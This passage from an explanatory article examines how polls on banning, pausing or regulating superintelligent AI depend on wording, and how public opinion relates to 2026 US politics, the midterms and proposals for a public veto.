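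Only one of these polls, another by Bryson Gillette, asked about superintelligence by name. It surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The previous year's 64% came from different people answering a different question, so the lower figure doesn't show a fall.

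September's alarming news seems to have changed opinion about the pace of AI very little. In February, 63% of Americans already said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The comparison is rough because Pew also let respondents say they weren't sure, and 16% did, but it makes a dramatic shift unlikely.

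Nearly all of this polling is American, although a prohibition would have to cover other countries to work. Britons gave similar answers in a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence. *Time* reported that 60% would outlaw developing AI smarter than humans, and that 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Chinese opinion would matter far more than British opinion to whether a prohibition could hold, because China has the strongest AI companies outside the United States.

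### "Ban", "pause", "slow" and "until it is safe"

A pollster can get almost any level of support for stopping AI by changing the alternatives. The clearest demonstration is in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels in June 2026. The institute, a policy group, described three approaches to the most advanced AI and asked people to choose between them two at a time:

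- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Mandatory standards beat a ban by 66% to 21%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Among the same voters, 21% chose a ban when the alternative was strict standards, and 63% chose it when the alternative was no regulation. These answers are compatible, because someone who likes strict standards best can still prefer a ban to no regulation. Together, the results put standards first, the ban second and no regulation last.

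The descriptions of the options were not neutral. The standards were meant to prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, which is attractive if they can do so. The option without regulation left users with all responsibility for illegal use. People who doubt that standards can guarantee control might have chosen differently if the question had mentioned that doubt.

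The ban was also temporary, covering AI more powerful than today's only until research had proved it safe. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The two ideas are similar, but only 21% chose the option called a "ban" when they could choose standards instead. This is partly because a ban on anything more powerful than today's AI would take effect at once, while the statement about control applies only to AI smarter than humans. The question format probably explains much of the rest, since people could agree with that statement without giving up another option.

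| What people supported | What else they could choose | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning AI more powerful than today's until proved safe | Mandatory standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| Never developing superhuman AI | Developing it once safe, among others | 30% | Bryson Gillette |
| Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, and two other options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
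| Pausing, because AI is good enough | Continuing, for the benefits | 48% | The Express Tribune |
| Opposing companies that build superintelligence | Not opposing them | 58% | Mousicos |
| Banning AI more powerful than today's until proved safe | No regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | Opposing it, or neither | 64% | Future of Life Institute |
| Not building AI smarter than humans until it can be controlled | Disagreeing | 82% | AI Policy Institute |

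Support for stopping is lowest in polls that also offer a milder option. In Quinnipiac's question, 47% wanted to slow down, and 23% chose one of the two remaining options or had no opinion. Without "slow down" on the list, many of the 47% would presumably have chosen to stop.

The phrase "until it is safe" appeals both to people who expect proof of safety next year and to people who think no such proof is possible. It also doesn't specify who would judge the proof, and most people would give different answers depending on whether the judge was OpenAI or the United Nations.

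People's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes also affects poll results. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI down, but 37% opposed it when the question was about opposing such regulation. These figures add up to 108%, so at least eight points must come from the wording. Supporters outnumber opponents in both versions, but by a much smaller margin in the second.

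When the AI Policy Institute tested eight versions of a question about federal oversight, a majority supported it in every version, though support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% favoured strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation to promote innovation. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). These polls are good evidence that people want more control over AI, but not that they want a particular law.

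### How settled these opinions are

Opinions that people make up on the spot should change when someone asks again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania tested this by interviewing 1,241 Americans twice in 2026, about four months apart. The tables in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show a correlation of 0.64 between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years. Their reports of how often they had used AI in the past month were about as consistent, with a correlation of 0.66, though some people's use will really have changed between interviews.

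Attitudes to regulation were steady overall. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in the spring and 68% in the summer, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 8% said it had done too much. These questions were about AI in general. People have had less occasion to form a view about superintelligence, so their answers about it are probably less stable.

### From an open letter to a "Super Intelligence Force"

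Politicians ignored much of this opinion before 2026. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, published on Schneier on Security, describes how Trump signed an order against state AI laws even though Congress had almost unanimously rejected an earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In a June AI Policy Institute poll on who should make the rules, only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, wanted to bar the states from acting.

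On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI's development of better AI, the feedback loop that Good had described, if necessary, but they didn't ask for an immediate halt.

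Amodei's call in September went further, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported it. In November, Amodei set out possible laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

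This plan, which consists of compulsory standards and a slower pace, is closer to what most voters choose than the Statement on Superintelligence is. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review. But voters might not trust the person proposing the plan. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, though a power to block training would restrict companies like Anthropic the most.

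Trump's position on AI shifted back and forth between September and November. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He met the heads of leading AI companies at a summit later that month, and on October 4 he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

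The timing of the task force fits several possible causes, and nothing shows which of them mattered: the polls, the break-ins, the warnings from company heads and the approaching election. Labow reports that only 31% of Americans approved of how Trump was handling AI. Trump gave up the word "hoax" more readily than his opposition to regulation, and Mousicos notes that no federal law on AI had passed by the end of October.

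### Whether the issue moved votes

Polls before the November 2026 midterm elections suggest that few voters cared about superintelligence or saw a difference between the parties on it. Voters had to do both for the issue to change their votes.

Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and still ranked other issues higher. One explanation is that they don't care, as the title says. Some may have picked "likely" without much conviction, as with the Yahoo poll's predictions about AI. Others may think no candidate can do anything about it, in which case it makes sense to vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

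Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune, that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, then said he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

Neither party had a clear advantage in voters' trust on AI. According to Labow, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast, but both groups want it kept under human control, so promising that wouldn't set a candidate apart from an opponent.

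AI did enter the campaigns through data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61%. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that local critics complained about noise, falling property values, and the demand for water and electricity, and that candidates, especially Democrats, took up the cause. This may well have moved votes in some places. But people who object to a data centre nearby haven't expressed a view on superintelligence, even if blocking enough data centres would slow its development.

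Support for banning local data centres also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% would ban them if the alternative was data centres with no AI rules. Support fell to 38% when the alternative included safety requirements and help for displaced workers.

AI could matter more in later elections. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it only 29th of 39 issues in importance, but found that it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue.

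### Whether public opinion should settle the matter

The Statement on Superintelligence would give the public a veto, because the prohibition it calls for could not be lifted without public support. The main argument for a veto is that companies should have people's consent before building a machine that might kill them or take away their influence over the future, and the companies building it didn't ask. Another argument is that many of the people who know most about advanced AI have a personal stake in the decision, because they own shares in the companies that make it or have built careers on warning about it.

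How much danger to accept in return for cures and wealth isn't a technical question, so expertise doesn't give researchers the right to settle it for everyone else. Two researchers could agree that there is a 5% chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

One argument against a public veto is that a majority can't settle a policy if it becomes a minority when the poll adds another option. Another is that whether a particular method can control a superintelligence is a question of fact, and a large majority can be wrong about it in either direction. A third is that if superintelligence could cure diseases, some people would die while the public decided, although a fatal mistake with superintelligence would be much harder to reverse than a delay.

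People might also support a superintelligence for bad reasons, such as trusting it just because it was charming and useful. The statement guards against this by requiring scientific agreement too. It guards less well against the opposite problem, in which developers solve the technical difficulties but old films still make people afraid. The public would then be refusing something safe, though it might have other reasons to refuse, such as not wanting to live in a world run by machines.

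People seem to want to leave some decisions about AI to others. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, they most often chose international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, with national government agencies a close second and technology companies fourth. This suggests that the public, through elected governments, should decide how much risk to accept, and independent scientists should judge whether a system meets that standard. It is difficult to find institutions that people trust to do this. The Fox News poll found little agreement about who should regulate AI, and in other polls most voters distrusted the companies or preferred neither party.

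Better polling would help governments learn what people think after hearing the arguments. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) wrote a questionnaire that describes some experts' fear that highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable, and the views of experts who disagree. Pollsters using this method could also explain the drawbacks of each policy, including what a ban would mean if China didn't join it. Informed answers would still depend partly on who wrote the briefing, but they would be a better basis for decisions than yes-or-no answers from respondents who had mostly thought about superintelligence for less than a minute.
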